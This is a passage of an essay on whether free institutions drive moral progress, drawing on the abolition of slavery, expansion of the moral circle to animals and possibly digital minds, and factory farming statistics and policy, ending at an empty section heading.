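Defenders of moral progress most often cite the abolition of slavery. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown traces the organised campaign largely to the Quakers, a small Protestant group. Some Quakers were arguing against slavery by the 1680s, although many others owned slaves. The dissenters thought slavery required violence, which their faith rejected, and encouraged luxury and pride. Quakers had no priesthood that could declare this view heretical, so the dissenters kept arguing. By the 1760s and 1770s they had won, and Quaker communities began to expel members who would not give up their slaves.

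Where they lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, slaves were usually 5 to 10% of the population and did much the same work as poor whites. People there saw slavery every day but could imagine life without it. There were also a few dissenters among the Quakers in Barbados, where sugar and slavery were the whole economy, but others soon silenced them. This suggests that freedom of conscience works best when the people who use it don't threaten everybody's livelihood.

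The wider movement relied on freedoms that a closed society would have denied it. Abolitionists published pamphlets, organised petitions, criticised lawmakers and boycotted sugar. In the 1840s, seven years after escaping from slavery, Frederick Douglass began a tour of Britain and Ireland in which he made some 300 speeches in nineteen months. Stuart Anderson-Davis credits him with hundreds of newspaper articles and with reviving a movement that had largely stalled after Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833.

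Enslaved people had been resisting much longer. They ran away, broke tools, killed their owners and set up free communities in the backcountry, although they risked mutilation if caught. The rebellion that started in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, destroyed what was then the richest slave colony in the Americas. Brown thinks it is extraordinary that slaves rebelled at all, given the terror they lived under.

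Relatively free governments protected slavery for generations. Around 1700, Britain's monarchy, Parliament, church and public all supported it. West Indian planters were rich and well connected, and according to The Conversation, slavery ended only when a series of political crises split the pro-slavery coalition that had dominated British politics for decades. Most Britons could not vote in 1833, so abolition was more a success for free speech and association than for democracy. The United States gave the vote to an unusually large share of its white men but kept slavery longer than most of Latin America.

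Free debate also helped slavery's defenders. Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully while others, who had once merely tolerated it, began to defend it as an ideal. In 1861, hoping to avoid a civil war, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject. Too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Williams cites the amendment, in which an elected legislature tried to give up its power to correct a grave moral mistake, as an example of what not to do.

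### Whether abolition was coming anyway

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future*, relying heavily on Brown's research, that abolition was contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened. Brown says nobody can prove this either way, but he thinks abolition was "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth century. Slavery was profitable and as old as recorded history, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give it up. Abolition required good ideals, but influential people also had to find it useful. He compares the difficulty of imagining the Americas without slavery to that of giving up fossil fuels.

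Another reason Brown doubts that abolition was inevitable is that a lasting movement against slavery as such arose only once. Greek and Roman writers felt a need to justify slavery, which suggests that somebody was questioning it. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans, and later Islamic revivals in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians, but these campaigns defended only particular groups. In the 80,000 Hours summary of Brown's argument, an inevitable change should have had several independent movements behind it, so that another could succeed if one failed.

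Many readers of MacAskill's book doubt that slavery could have survived into the age of computers. They think the arguments against it are too compelling, or that industrial economies would have made it obsolete. The fact that there was only one abolition movement is weaker evidence against them than it seems. If the chance of such a movement was constant, one in about thirty centuries would imply a roughly 10% chance of another in the following three. But industrialisation also happened only once, and if it greatly raised the chance of abolition, the earlier centuries are very weak evidence of what would have happened without the Quakers. And once Britain had started to suppress the slave trade abroad, later movements could no longer be fully independent.

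Neither view fully supports the case for liberalism. If economic growth would have ended slavery under any government, free institutions deserve little of the credit. If abolition depended on an unusual sect in an unusual place, free institutions may have been necessary, but they were far from enough to guarantee it. The second view fits the liberal argument better because it implies that the institutions and values that prevail can make a lasting difference, but it also implies that a free society could easily have kept a terrible practice for centuries more.

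### Why protest can correct moral bias

Anderson uses abolition to explain how moral learning works. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral principles as rules that everyone living under them could accept. In her view, philosophers cannot discover these alone because they are unrepresentative and do not know what other people can accept. Powerful people are even worse placed, because they have usually arranged the rules to suit themselves and can ignore anyone who complains.

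Anderson's example is the Marquis de Condorcet, whose theorem about majorities is one of the best-known arguments for democracy. He believed that both women and slaves were denied their rights, and he wanted women to have equal rights at once. But because he worried about the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, he proposed to free slaves so gradually that most of those born in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He had the right principle but applied it fully only to people more like himself, and Anderson sees no reason for the difference except bias.

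American slaveholders had an answer to every abstract argument against slavery. They wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier and more secure than wage workers in the North, whose employers could dismiss them in a recession. Anderson thinks slaves refuted this better than any philosopher could by continually escaping to the North. No stream of free workers moved south to become slaves.

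She uses "contention" for the ways people complain about rules imposed on them, demand new ones and disrupt the normal operation of the old ones. Examples include strikes, boycotts, escapes and mass petitions. Through contention, the powerful learn what other people will not accept, and they face consequences if they ignore it. She says that during the civil rights movement, white southerners were happy to talk about segregation for ever. Change came when protests disrupted daily life and television showed the violence of the system. This embarrassed northern companies, which pressed their southern stores to desegregate.

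Contention still mattered after slavery ended. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean, and freed people fought over the terms. Anderson (2014) concludes in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people won more freedom than they would have had if societies had simply followed the abstract moral arguments of many white abolitionists.

Slaveholders resisted too, and went to war rather than accept abolition, so resistance alone cannot show which side is right. Anderson also needs to claim that the existing rules already favour the powerful, so that protest from below corrects a bias that protest from above would protect. That is plausible for slavery, but people often disagree about who holds the power.

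Suffering an injustice does not always make people oppose it. Brown describes West African princes who traded slaves, were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas, and resumed slave trading as soon as they got home. They objected to their own enslavement but still accepted the practice. Contention improves a society's principles only if the victims of an injustice or their allies challenge the rule that allows it.

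Contention by the victims also can't be the only way to make progress. Parliaments have passed laws against cruelty to children, including infants too young to protest. But if Anderson is right about how strongly power biases people, beings who cannot protest are at a serious disadvantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude and never complain. Even if that servitude were wrong, their behavior would not show it.

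### Whether free reflection would lead people to the same values

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even if nothing prevented them from reflecting. People may therefore not find the right values without protest, even with enough time, freedom and good advice.

They do not find present agreement about values very encouraging. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for many different purposes. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer may want very different worlds. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after intense pressure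 from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People also have not reflected on their values for long, and their views may diverge much more as they continue, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view may strike most people as strange or even alien. MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider whether believing that something is wrong automatically gives people a motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, just as many already dislike hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If it doesn't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, like those who agree that they should give to charity but don't.

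If moral realism is false, there may be nothing that leads different people to the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

Better advice would correct factual errors, but people might choose AI advisers the way politicians choose human ones, to help with their existing aims rather than question them. More wealth may not make people much more altruistic either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

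Goldstein and Salib respond to the worry about avoidance by arguing that groups that isolate themselves win fewer converts. Liberal institutions add to this disadvantage by forcing citizens to engage with other people's values if they want to get anything done.

The disadvantage of shutting out rival views depends on how a group grows. Suppose an open movement of 1,000 people gains 5% a year through persuasion and loses 2% to rival views. After a century it has about 19,000 members. A closed sect that starts at the same size, loses nobody and grows by 1% a year through births has only about 2,700. But if births increase the sect by 4% a year, it reaches about 50,000 and overtakes the open movement. AI could reduce the disadvantage further, because a group with machines to do its work would have less need to trade or cooperate with outsiders.

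People can also avoid a single topic. A merchant may trade widely, leave the room whenever someone brings up charity, and lose almost nothing by it. Goldstein and Salib's reply is therefore more convincing about sects that withdraw from society than about people's ordinary reluctance to think about their own wrongdoing, which is probably more common.

Their reply requires that open discussion favour the truth. Even if it does, a slight advantage would produce a majority but not full agreement, because some people would keep returning to the false view. A majority could still be enough to change a law in a democracy.

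Too much confidence in moral convergence would weaken the case for freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if reflection reliably led people to the right values and made them act on those values, a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this. Liberals who rely on moral progress have to think that people's values tend to improve much more when others can challenge them than when nobody can.

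MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. They think that even a minority with the right values could trade with everyone else. For example, someone who cares about animals could pay a shop to sell meat substitutes more cheaply, and both sides would be satisfied. But animals have nothing to trade, so such a bargain helps them only if someone with money cares about them. MacAskill now thinks that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10% of its potential value, up from his estimate of less than 1% when he wrote *What We Owe the Future*.

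## The moral circle and how its extent is measured

Whether people will spend money on helping animals depends largely on how far their moral circle extends.

In the second century the Stoic philosopher Hierocles wrote that each of us is surrounded by circles of people, and that our duties are strongest to those nearest us. According to *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021), the historian William Lecky added the idea that the circle grows. In 1869 Lecky tried to explain why people in different ages judge the same thing differently, such as gladiators killing each other for sport. He thought that moral standards vary but tend to change in one direction, with benevolence extending at first only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals.

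### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer tried to explain this trend in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks concern for others began as an instinct that humans share with other social animals, and that it changed when humans started asking each other for reasons. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered but lets nobody take hers. If they ask why, she can't just say that she benefits, because any of them could say the same. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, for instance that good warriors like her deserve more food. That may be self-serving, but it commits her to letting anyone who fights equally well have as much, and to taking less herself when she can no longer fight well.

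So far this requires only fairness within the tribe. But someone who accepts that "it benefits me" is no justification will find it hard to defend "it benefits my tribe", since members of other tribes can say the same. Singer thinks this reasoning also applies to nations, races and species, so moral concern must extend to all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel pleasure or pain. He is unsure whether oysters are sentient. On his view, similar pains should count equally, but humans and mice need not be treated alike, because humans have interests that mice lack, for example in education.

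Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people step onto without knowing how far it will take them. Progress can be uneven. Many European states used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died in their territory. France's revolutionary assembly abolished this practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, but Napoleon's legal code soon limited the reform to foreigners whose countries gave the French similar rights. France dropped that restriction in 1819. England didn't give foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870.

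A tribe could justify its conduct only to its own members, and Singer admits that this would often serve its interests better. He doesn't believe in moral truths that exist independently of what anyone wants, so he thinks "our tribe comes first" can only be a preference, which people should weigh impartially against everyone else's. But weighing preferences impartially assumes that outsiders' preferences count, which the tribe denies.

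There is also the practical problem that animals can't ask humans to explain themselves. In Singer's example, the other members of the tribe ask the woman to do so. Foreigners can ask too, and some can back their demands with military force. Humans would have to ask on a pig's behalf, and most have a reason not to because they like eating pork.

### What it means to count someone

Anthis and Paez say a community's circle has expanded if some beings who used to get less than full moral consideration now get more. People can agree that a circle has expanded in this sense and still think the change was a mistake. The definition also leaves out losses, so if a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 and starts caring about two groups of 100 each, its circle counts as expanded even though it contains 800 fewer beings.

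Anthis and Paez also distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as well as humans can, yet only about 5 or 6% have called themselves vegetarian since 1999. Behaviour can suggest a wider circle than a person has, because a man who gives up meat to protect his heart may not care about animals at all.

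People can also care about a being and be wrong about what is good for it. A woman who cares deeply about chickens might believe that any life is better than none, and so buy as much chicken as she can, because farmed chickens would not exist if nobody ate them. Chickens are inside her moral circle, but if their lives are mostly suffering, she does them more harm than a neighbour who never thinks about chickens and eats lentils because they taste better. Later generations may know more about animals and correct such mistakes, unless society has already locked in her belief along with her concern.

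Concern also comes in degrees. MichaelA (2020), in *Moral circles*, points out that someone might care less about a being because they think it can feel less, its interests matter less, or it is less likely to matter at all. For example, a person might be certain that humans matter but think there is only a 25% chance that digital minds do. Circles can differ in shape too. It makes little sense to ask whose circle is bigger when one person cares about every animal alive today but hardly at all about the future, and another cares about all future humans but no animals.

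### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Early psychological studies followed Singer in treating beings as either inside the circle or outside it, as Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) explain. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, introduced a graded measure. Participants place 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, in one of four zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Points |
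|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, with a personal duty to ensure their welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with much less personal responsibility | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | No concern, because feeling any would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 |

The total runs from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online averaged 44. They ranked family and friends first, followed by members of their own group, people they revered, stigmatised people and outsiders. The more sentient animals came next, then the environment, the less sentient animals, plants and finally villains. Scores had no significant relationship with age, sex, religiosity or politics, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

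Crimston and colleagues then tested whether moral expansiveness scores predict willingness to make sacrifices. They asked 289 Americans to imagine a dictator about to wipe out various groups, from people in their home town to chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Participants said how many members of each group would have to be at risk before they would give their own life to save the group. People with higher scores were more willing to die, even after the researchers controlled for seventeen other characteristics, such as empathy and belief in an afterlife. The effect was small, with willingness rising by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in score. Few people know what they would really do in such a situation, but another of the studies linked higher scores to volunteering.

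People with very different moral circles can get the same total score. Someone who put every human except the villains in the inner circle and everything else outside would score 45, as would someone who put only family, friends, animals, plants and the environment in the inner circle and all other humans outside. The zones also combine concern with responsibility, so a person who thinks fish matter greatly but that other people are responsible for them has no obvious zone to put them in.

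Averages can also differ for reasons other than moral change. A second sample of 119 people from the same website averaged 54, ten points more than the first. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so something about the recruitment or setting probably affected the answers. Anyone using the scale to show that a country's moral circle had grown would have to rule out such effects.

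The ten categories leave out AI systems, which other researchers have studied. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely exclude AI systems from the moral circle but express some concern for their welfare and rights. This concern grows when researchers emphasise that a system is humanlike, helpful, autonomous or able to feel. In a nationally representative American survey cited in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), one in five adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

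So only 38% clearly support legal rights for an AI, even when the question describes it as sentient. Like the figures on farmed animals, this suggests that people often don't protect a being even when they recognise that it can feel. The 38% may also overstate support, because people are more open to AI sentience in the abstract than in concrete cases, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025).

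### Beings that used to count

Lecky's sequence leaves out beings that people used to count and no longer do, which makes the growth of the circle look steady. The essayist Gwern Branwen lists many of them in *The Narrowing Circle*. The ancient Greeks consulted gods on matters of state and filled temples with gifts to them. In many societies, families made offerings to their ancestors and kept land partly to protect their tombs. Today courts often override the wishes of the dead, and few people can name their great-grandparents. Manufacturers have ground Egyptian mummies into brown paint. Snakes are no longer sacred in most places, and rats are no longer put on trial, as they were in medieval Europe, where courts sometimes acquitted them.

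Gwern's list also includes fetuses and prisoners. Attitudes to abortion and infanticide have gone back and forth. An early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed babies, and a later one banned infanticide but had little effect. As for prisoners, the US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. Gwern doubts that this is much better than the floggings of earlier centuries, because the lashes were at least counted.

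An obvious reply is that people stopped honouring gods because they stopped believing in them, so they changed their minds about facts, not morals. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point about witches. Someone who doesn't execute witches because he thinks there are none deserves no moral credit for it, just as a man isn't being kind to mice if he stops setting traps because he thinks he has none.

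This is fair, but the same reasoning applies to apparent expansions of the circle. If losing belief in gods doesn't shrink the circle, then learning that fish feel pain doesn't expand it, at least for people who already thought all pain mattered. Scientific opinion about animals has changed a great deal since around 1981, when many scientists dismissed the zoologist Donald Griffin for even discussing animal awareness. By 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists had declared that humans are not the only animals with the brain structures that generate consciousness. Some apparent moral progress towards animals may therefore reflect better knowledge of biology rather than a change in values.

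Prisoners are a better example of possible narrowing, because nobody doubts that they exist and can suffer. Farmed animals are more disputed. Anthis and Paez think the circle implied by people's choices has clearly narrowed, because factory farms now hold more than 100 billion animals. The EA Forum post *The moral circle is not a circle* replies that farmed animals were already well outside it. The reply seems right, but a society can do much more harm without becoming more callous, by gaining power over beings it never cared about.

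### Why the circle may matter so much in the long run

Anthis and Paez argue that the main danger for the far future is the same combination of great power and limited concern.

1. Most of the sentient beings who will ever live may live in the far future, and most of those may be animals or digital minds.
2. These beings will largely depend on whoever holds power.
3. Their treatment will depend heavily on whether the powerful count their interests.
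4. People alive now can influence whom the powerful will count.
5. So the extent of the moral circle may matter more than most other features of the future.

For premise 1, they point out that humans are already a small minority. Earth has about 8 billion people, more than 100 billion domestic animals and perhaps over 10<sup>18</sup> insects and other tiny creatures. If humanity settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, it could support something like 10<sup>38</sup> people, or an even larger number of simpler minds, which would need less energy.

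Nobody knows whether digital minds can feel anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can, and that if they can, there will be 1,000 of them for every human. The expected number of sentient digital minds is then 100 per human. If each can feel a hundredth as much as a human, together they matter about as much as all humans do. If each can feel only a ten-thousandth as much, together they matter about a hundredth as much. So large numbers alone don't show that digital minds matter much, because that also depends on how much each one can feel.

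Premise 2 is much more likely to hold for animals than for digital minds, because some AI systems might own property, vote or run governments, and could then protect their own interests. The most vulnerable digital minds would be simple or isolated ones that could suffer but had no bargaining power.

Factory farming supports premise 3, since farmers don't need to hate animals to make them suffer. Anthis and Paez imagine people exploiting digital minds with the same indifference, for galactic-scale construction, for entertainment or for experiments. But indifference does little harm when hurting someone isn't useful. If a computer program that feels nothing can do the work more cheaply, nobody has a commercial reason to create one that suffers.

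Anthis and Paez also worry that someone might build hardware designed to suffer as much as possible, perhaps as a threat. Such a threat works only on people who care about the victims, so widening the moral circle could backfire by making it more tempting.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has questioned premise 4, arguing that people's values will change anyway as they reflect and that moral campaigners pushing in opposite directions may partly cancel each other out. Anthis and Paez reply that concern for one group seems to encourage concern for others. William Wilberforce, for example, campaigned against the slave trade and also helped found Britain's main animal protection society. Studies have also found that people who see a sharp divide between humans and animals tend to be more prejudiced against other groups of humans. But both kinds of evidence could also be explained by some people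 being more compassionate than others, so they don't show that extending concern to one group leads people to extend it to others.

Anthis and Paez think society is unlikely to exclude women or racial minorities again. They are more worried that the moral circle will keep growing but never include the beings least like us. If values were locked in before it included them, those beings could be excluded permanently.

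The argument is even more important for people who think suffering matters more than happiness. Anthis and Paez imagine creating a world with a 99% chance of extraordinary bliss for everyone and a 1% chance of extraordinary torment. Someone who thinks the torment is 50 times as bad as the bliss is good should create this world, because 0.99 is more than 0.01 × 50, but someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad should not.

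### Counting too many, and creating more to count

A society can also make its moral circle too large. If 100 people share 100 units of food and then admit 900 beings that have no real interests, an equal division leaves each person with a tenth of a unit. Anthis and Paez accept this risk but think wrongful exclusion has been far more common than wrongful inclusion.

Gwern's examples make that hard to believe. If the gods never existed, most societies have wrongly included them in the moral circle, often at great expense. People fed and housed the gods, and killed animals and sometimes humans to please them.

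The philosopher Jeff Sebo has a better argument for a wide circle. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, he says that treating someone who can suffer as an object is worse than the reverse. He would give some consideration to any being with more than a negligible chance of mattering, and more to those more likely to matter. In the food example, this would protect most of the original shares if the newcomers were very unlikely to have interests.

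Sebo also points out that humans keep creating new candidates for moral concern. Breeders produce animals that grow unnaturally fast, scientists create embryos and animals with genes from several species, and companies build increasingly complex AI systems. The moral circle can therefore grow while the number of moral patients outside it grows faster. If a society includes 50 out of 100 moral patients, and a century later includes 100 out of 1,000, its circle has doubled, but the number it ignores has risen from 50 to 900.

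Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should recognise by 2030 that they have a duty to give AI systems some moral consideration, because the chance that some are conscious is not negligible. People who accept this may still give consideration to the wrong systems. Some viewers of videos showing people hitting Boston Dynamics robots felt concern for the robots, although there is little reason to think the robots felt the blows. Since people respond to humanlike features, a company could make a chatbot seem more deserving by giving it a gentle voice, while a sentient system that managed a warehouse and never spoke to anyone might get no sympathy.

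### Support for liberal values, or an objection to them

Some liberals defend free societies by pointing out that the moral circle has grown under free institutions. Singer quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American racism around 1940 and called democracy a "government by discussion". Myrdal thought public debate forced white Americans to appeal to principles about all human beings, and that this exposed the conflict between those principles and their treatment of black people. But Singer notes that people discuss morality in every society, though more in democracies. Wealth and scientific knowledge were also growing, so a liberal would need to show that freedom itself helped expand the circle.

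Critics point out that the moral circle has not expanded to include most animals. This is a serious objection only if that is unlikely to change. In 1981 Singer thought the expansion to animals was only just beginning, and a few decades may be too short a time to judge it.

Both sides could be right about the past, but their expectations for the future depend on why the moral circle grew. If people widened it because they noticed their own inconsistency, as Singer thinks, free debate should eventually help animals and digital minds too. If they widened it mainly because excluded people put pressure on them, as Elizabeth Anderson's account of abolition suggests, progress may stop at beings who cannot strike, escape or petition. Spain's steps in 2008 towards giving great apes a right to life and freedom from torture are some evidence for Singer's view, though great apes are unusually like us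 and few people rely on them for food.

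## Factory farming as an objection to liberal optimism

A parliament can easily protect great apes because very few people eat them. Protecting chickens, pigs and fish is a harder test of a free society. People now farm far more of these animals than there are humans.

### How many animals people farm, and how they live

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses UN Food and Agriculture Organization data. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. The count excludes fish, which governments record by weight. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that fish farmers killed 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion.

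In 1961, 8.6 billion land animals were killed for food, according to *How Many Animals Are Killed For Food Everyday?* by Plant Based News, an advocacy outlet. The article gives no source for the figure, but other evidence also suggests that slaughter has increased since then. *Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries* reports that the number of poultry killed for meat eaten in the G20 rose from about 5 billion in 1961 to about 50 billion in 2020. The world's population has grown less than threefold since 1961, so the number of land animals slaughtered per person each year has risen from about 3 to nearly 11. Fishcount estimates that the number of farmed fish grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019.

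The share of these animals living on factory farms is harder to estimate, partly because the term has no agreed definition. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports global estimates of 74% for land animals and 94% for all farmed animals if nearly all fish farms count. These estimates come from the Sentience Institute, a think tank, which warns that the land figure relies heavily on a source with an unclear method. Better data for the United States give a share of 99%. American officials classify farms by how many animals they confine and for how long, not by how much space each animal has, but Our World in Data thinks few large farms give their animals much space.

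80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* describes the main practices. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that they can reach slaughter weight in five weeks, and many have trouble walking or breathing. A caged hen has about 0.07 square metres of space, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper, and cannot flap her wings or build a nest. Farmers often cut off the tips of hens' beaks with a hot blade, because crowded hens peck and wound each other. Egg producers grind up male chicks. In most countries, farmers keep pregnant pigs in crates too narrow to turn round in. Many fish suffocate slowly in air. Cattle and sheep generally have better lives than chickens and pigs, but they are a small minority of farmed animals.

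### Human rights and animal suffering grew together

*Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?* (2026), an EA Forum post by an American animal advocate called Alene, objects on historical grounds to the hope that free societies will treat animals well. She imagines medieval people who dream of democracy. When they see a man kill a chicken with a blunt knife, they assume that people with more rights will also be kinder to animals. People now have many more rights, but American slaughterhouses kill 9.5 billion birds a year. The birds typically go on a long journey first, which many do not survive, and workers hang the rest upside down by their legs before killing them.

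Alene argues that giving more power to a dominant group won't necessarily help the group it dominates. Some people use their freedom to campaign for animals, but many more use it in ways that harm them, such as starting foie gras companies or voting for the roads that refrigerated lorries use to deliver the product.

This history shows that animals do not automatically benefit when people gain rights. It is much weaker evidence that human freedom caused the harm, since wealth and technology could explain both trends. Before farmers had feed supplements and drugs, they could not keep thousands of birds alive indoors, and most families could not afford to eat chicken every week. Among the G20 countries, the number of poultry killed for meat grew fastest in Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, where it rose almost 300-fold. But many liberals credit free institutions with making countries rich,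 and if they are right, those institutions are also partly responsible for what people buy with the money.

Another reply is that factory farming is still young. Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone organised a lasting movement against it, while factory farming spread mostly after the Second World War. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines*, which *A ‘Life-Style Choice’ or a Philosophical Belief?* credits with first exposing it, came out in 1964, 62 years ago. A group of Quakers in Pennsylvania signed a well-known petition against slavery in 1688, and 62 years later, in 1750, the Atlantic slave trade was still growing. An observer in 1750 might have wrongly concluded that free debate would never end slavery.

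But factory farming does enormous harm while people debate it. If slaughter grew at a steady rate between 1961 and 2024, people killed about 2.1 trillion land animals in that time, roughly twenty times the number of humans who have ever lived. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire 145 years after the Quakers' petition. If factory farming lasted as long after Harrison's book, it would end in 2109. At the current growth rate, people would by then be slaughtering more than 400 billion land animals a year, though the real number would probably be lower because the growth rate has been falling.

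Conditions may also get worse. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* predicts that farmers will keep more animals on less land, and suggests that invertebrates could make up as much as 95% of the animals slaughtered in the groups it covers. If shrimp and insects can suffer, campaigners will have to win sympathy for animals that are much less like us than pigs are.

### Animals have no vote and nothing to trade

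The comparison with slavery assumes that free societies will eventually respond to animals as they responded to slaves. One objection is that such societies have little reason to do so, because animals cannot vote, sue or bargain.

Selectorate theory makes the point about voting more precise. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed it from the assumption that leaders want to stay in power. As Goldstein and Salib explain, the selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office.

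| Regime | Selectorate | Winning coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Large, such as all adult citizens | Large, just over half of the selectorate |
| Monarchy | Small, such as the nobility | Small, such as just over half of the nobles |
| Autocracy | Large | Small |

Leaders with small coalitions tend to buy loyalty with private gifts, while leaders with large ones tend to provide public goods, which many people can enjoy at once.

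Hens are outside the selectorate in every kind of regime, so no leader loses office by neglecting them. They may benefit by accident from some public goods, such as bird flu control, but others, such as Alene's roads, make it cheaper to raise and sell them. Selectorate theory gives no reason to expect more from autocrats, who also depend on human supporters.

Animals can still gain if voters care about them, but only as much as voters are willing to give. Suppose each voter's eggs come from one hen, and a ban on cages would cost each voter $15 a year. The average voter would pay $5 a year to get the hen out of her cage. If the hen's own gain is worth $50 a year, on some scale that compares it with human gains, the ban produces $55 of benefit at a cost of $15. But a politician who thinks only about votes will compare $5 with $15 and reject the ban.

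Courts do little to help beings that the law does not treat as persons. In 2022, New York's highest court refused to consider whether the Bronx Zoo was unlawfully detaining Happy, an elephant, because the procedure for challenging detention protects only humans. Advocates can sometimes sue on other grounds, but they usually have to show that someone broke a law protecting animals or harmed a human.

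Markets leave animals out for a similar reason. Economists call harm to someone outside a deal an externality, and Goldstein and Salib describe externalities as failures of bargaining. If bargaining were free, people who breathed a factory's smoke could pay its owner to pollute less. Goldstein and Salib expect technology to make bargaining cheaper, which should reduce such failures. Cheaper bargaining won't help a hen, because she has no money and cannot make an offer, so the price of her eggs covers her feed and housing but not her pain.

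A market can even be efficient in the usual economic sense while hens suffer. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If people would consider themselves worse off after uncaging a hen, keeping her caged can be Pareto efficient even if an economist counts her welfare, because she can't compensate them. Goldstein and Salib suggest taxing products that harm others. A tax on suffering could work in principle, but voters would have to agree to tax their own food.

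In *A Limited Defense of Factory Farming* (2022), Jonathan Ashbach defends the practice but accepts this criticism of markets. He argues that when cruelty saves resources, markets give a price advantage to the least scrupulous producer. He thinks governments should remove that advantage by making every producer follow the same rules.

### What advocates can do in a free society

Animals do have human advocates, who can speak out in a free country. Evelyn, a German supporter of democracy who replied to Alene, talked to an activist in Uganda who has to choose demands carefully to avoid the state's attention. Nobody there can criticise factory farming as openly as people do in Germany. Evelyn also thinks the close ties between agriculture and politics, which already cause trouble for activists, would do much more damage under an autocracy.

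Alene accepted that Ugandan activists should have more freedom but guessed that farmed animals suffer more in the United States, even per person, because Americans farm so many more of them. Another participant, Tobias Häberli, argued that democracy isn't the best cause to fund merely by being necessary for other good work. People also need water and the internet to help animals, but animal charities don't pay for these.

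This is a good argument about where donors should send their next dollar, which was Alene's main concern. It isn't an argument against free institutions, and Alene says she loves democracy. If animals can benefit only when humans notice their suffering and argue about it, Evelyn's point matters a lot in the long run, even though free speech has not yet helped them enough.

In the American dispute over filming on farms, the right to free speech, enforced by courts, has protected advocates from laws passed by elected legislatures. Several states have passed what critics call "ag-gag" laws to stop undercover investigators from taking jobs on farms and secretly recording what happens there. Federal courts have struck down all or part of these laws in Utah, Idaho and Kansas for violating freedom of speech. Alene points out that elected politicians passed the laws and unelected judges overturned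 them. She goes too far in saying that investigations are now allowed in every state, since an appeals court has let Iowa enforce several restrictions. But a country with elections and no protected right to free speech would presumably have kept all of these laws.

Elected governments have also banned some of the worst practices. In 1990 Britain outlawed veal crates, which confine calves so tightly that they can hardly move, and the European Union followed in 2006. The EU's ban on the barest cages for hens, passed in 1999, took full effect in 2012. Germany has banned the routine killing of male chicks since 2022. Alene agreed that Germany was a good example of free people standing up for animals, though she wished more free people did the same.

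The EU's broader plan to end cages has gone slowly. About 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition for it, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline and postponed the proposal until late 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a law, and farmers would probably get years to adapt. So in 2026, farmers in much of the EU can still legally keep hens in larger cages and confine pigs in crates for part of their lives.

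### What people say, what they buy and how they vote

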